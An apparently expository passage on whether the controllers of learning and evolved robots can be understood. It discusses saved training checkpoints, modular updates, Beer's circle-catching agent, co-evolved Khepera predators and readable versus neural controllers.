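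Reinforcement learning can also leave a record of what changed during training. Such and colleagues saved networks after one, two, four, six and ten hours of training so that others could see how they developed. A change in thousands of connection strengths is harder to interpret than an edited line of code, but people can compare how the saved versions behave.

Robots that keep learning after deployment may become easier to track. In their survey of humanoids, Nguyen and colleagues find that developers increasingly put updates into small, reversible modules and leave the main model unchanged. People can then switch off one module to see whether it caused a new behaviour, although they may still be unable to interpret the module itself.

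### Behaviour that depends on an opponent

Even a complete description of a controller may not explain what it does, because, Beer argues, behaviour belongs to the agent and its surroundings together. Beer's agent had the task of catching falling circles and avoiding falling diamonds. When Beer held objects still very close to it, the agent did the reverse, centring itself under diamonds and avoiding circles. Falling objects never put it in that situation, because by the time an object was that close, the agent would already have caught the circle or moved away from the diamond.

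In co-evolution, a robot's environment includes opponents that also evolve. A Khepera predator that sits and waits looks faulty if the prey is slow, but makes sense against prey that can outrun it. To explain the predator's controller, people need to know the opponents it evolved against as well as its own ancestors. An archive of past opponents, which designers usually keep to prevent cycling, can also provide this evidence. Without one, people may be unable to tell whether a strange reflex counters a past opponent or does nothing.

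### Does autonomy make robots harder to understand?

Autonomous learning can produce a readable controller. Sun and colleagues' agents revised the swimmer's program themselves and produced code that people can read, while HIL-SERL needed an operator's constant attention and produced neural networks. In both cases, readability depended on the form of controller the designers chose.

That choice is easier for some robots than for others. The landing and swimming programs received ready-made measurements such as height, speed and the direction of the target. A robot that works from camera images must first turn pixels into such measurements, usually with a neural network. The designer can still have a readable program make the decisions, as in RESET. People can then check those decisions, but a mistake in recognising an object may remain hard to explain.

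A system that improves without human involvement can produce new versions faster than anyone can study them. Readable code makes each version easier to review, but someone still has to review it or trust another program to do so.
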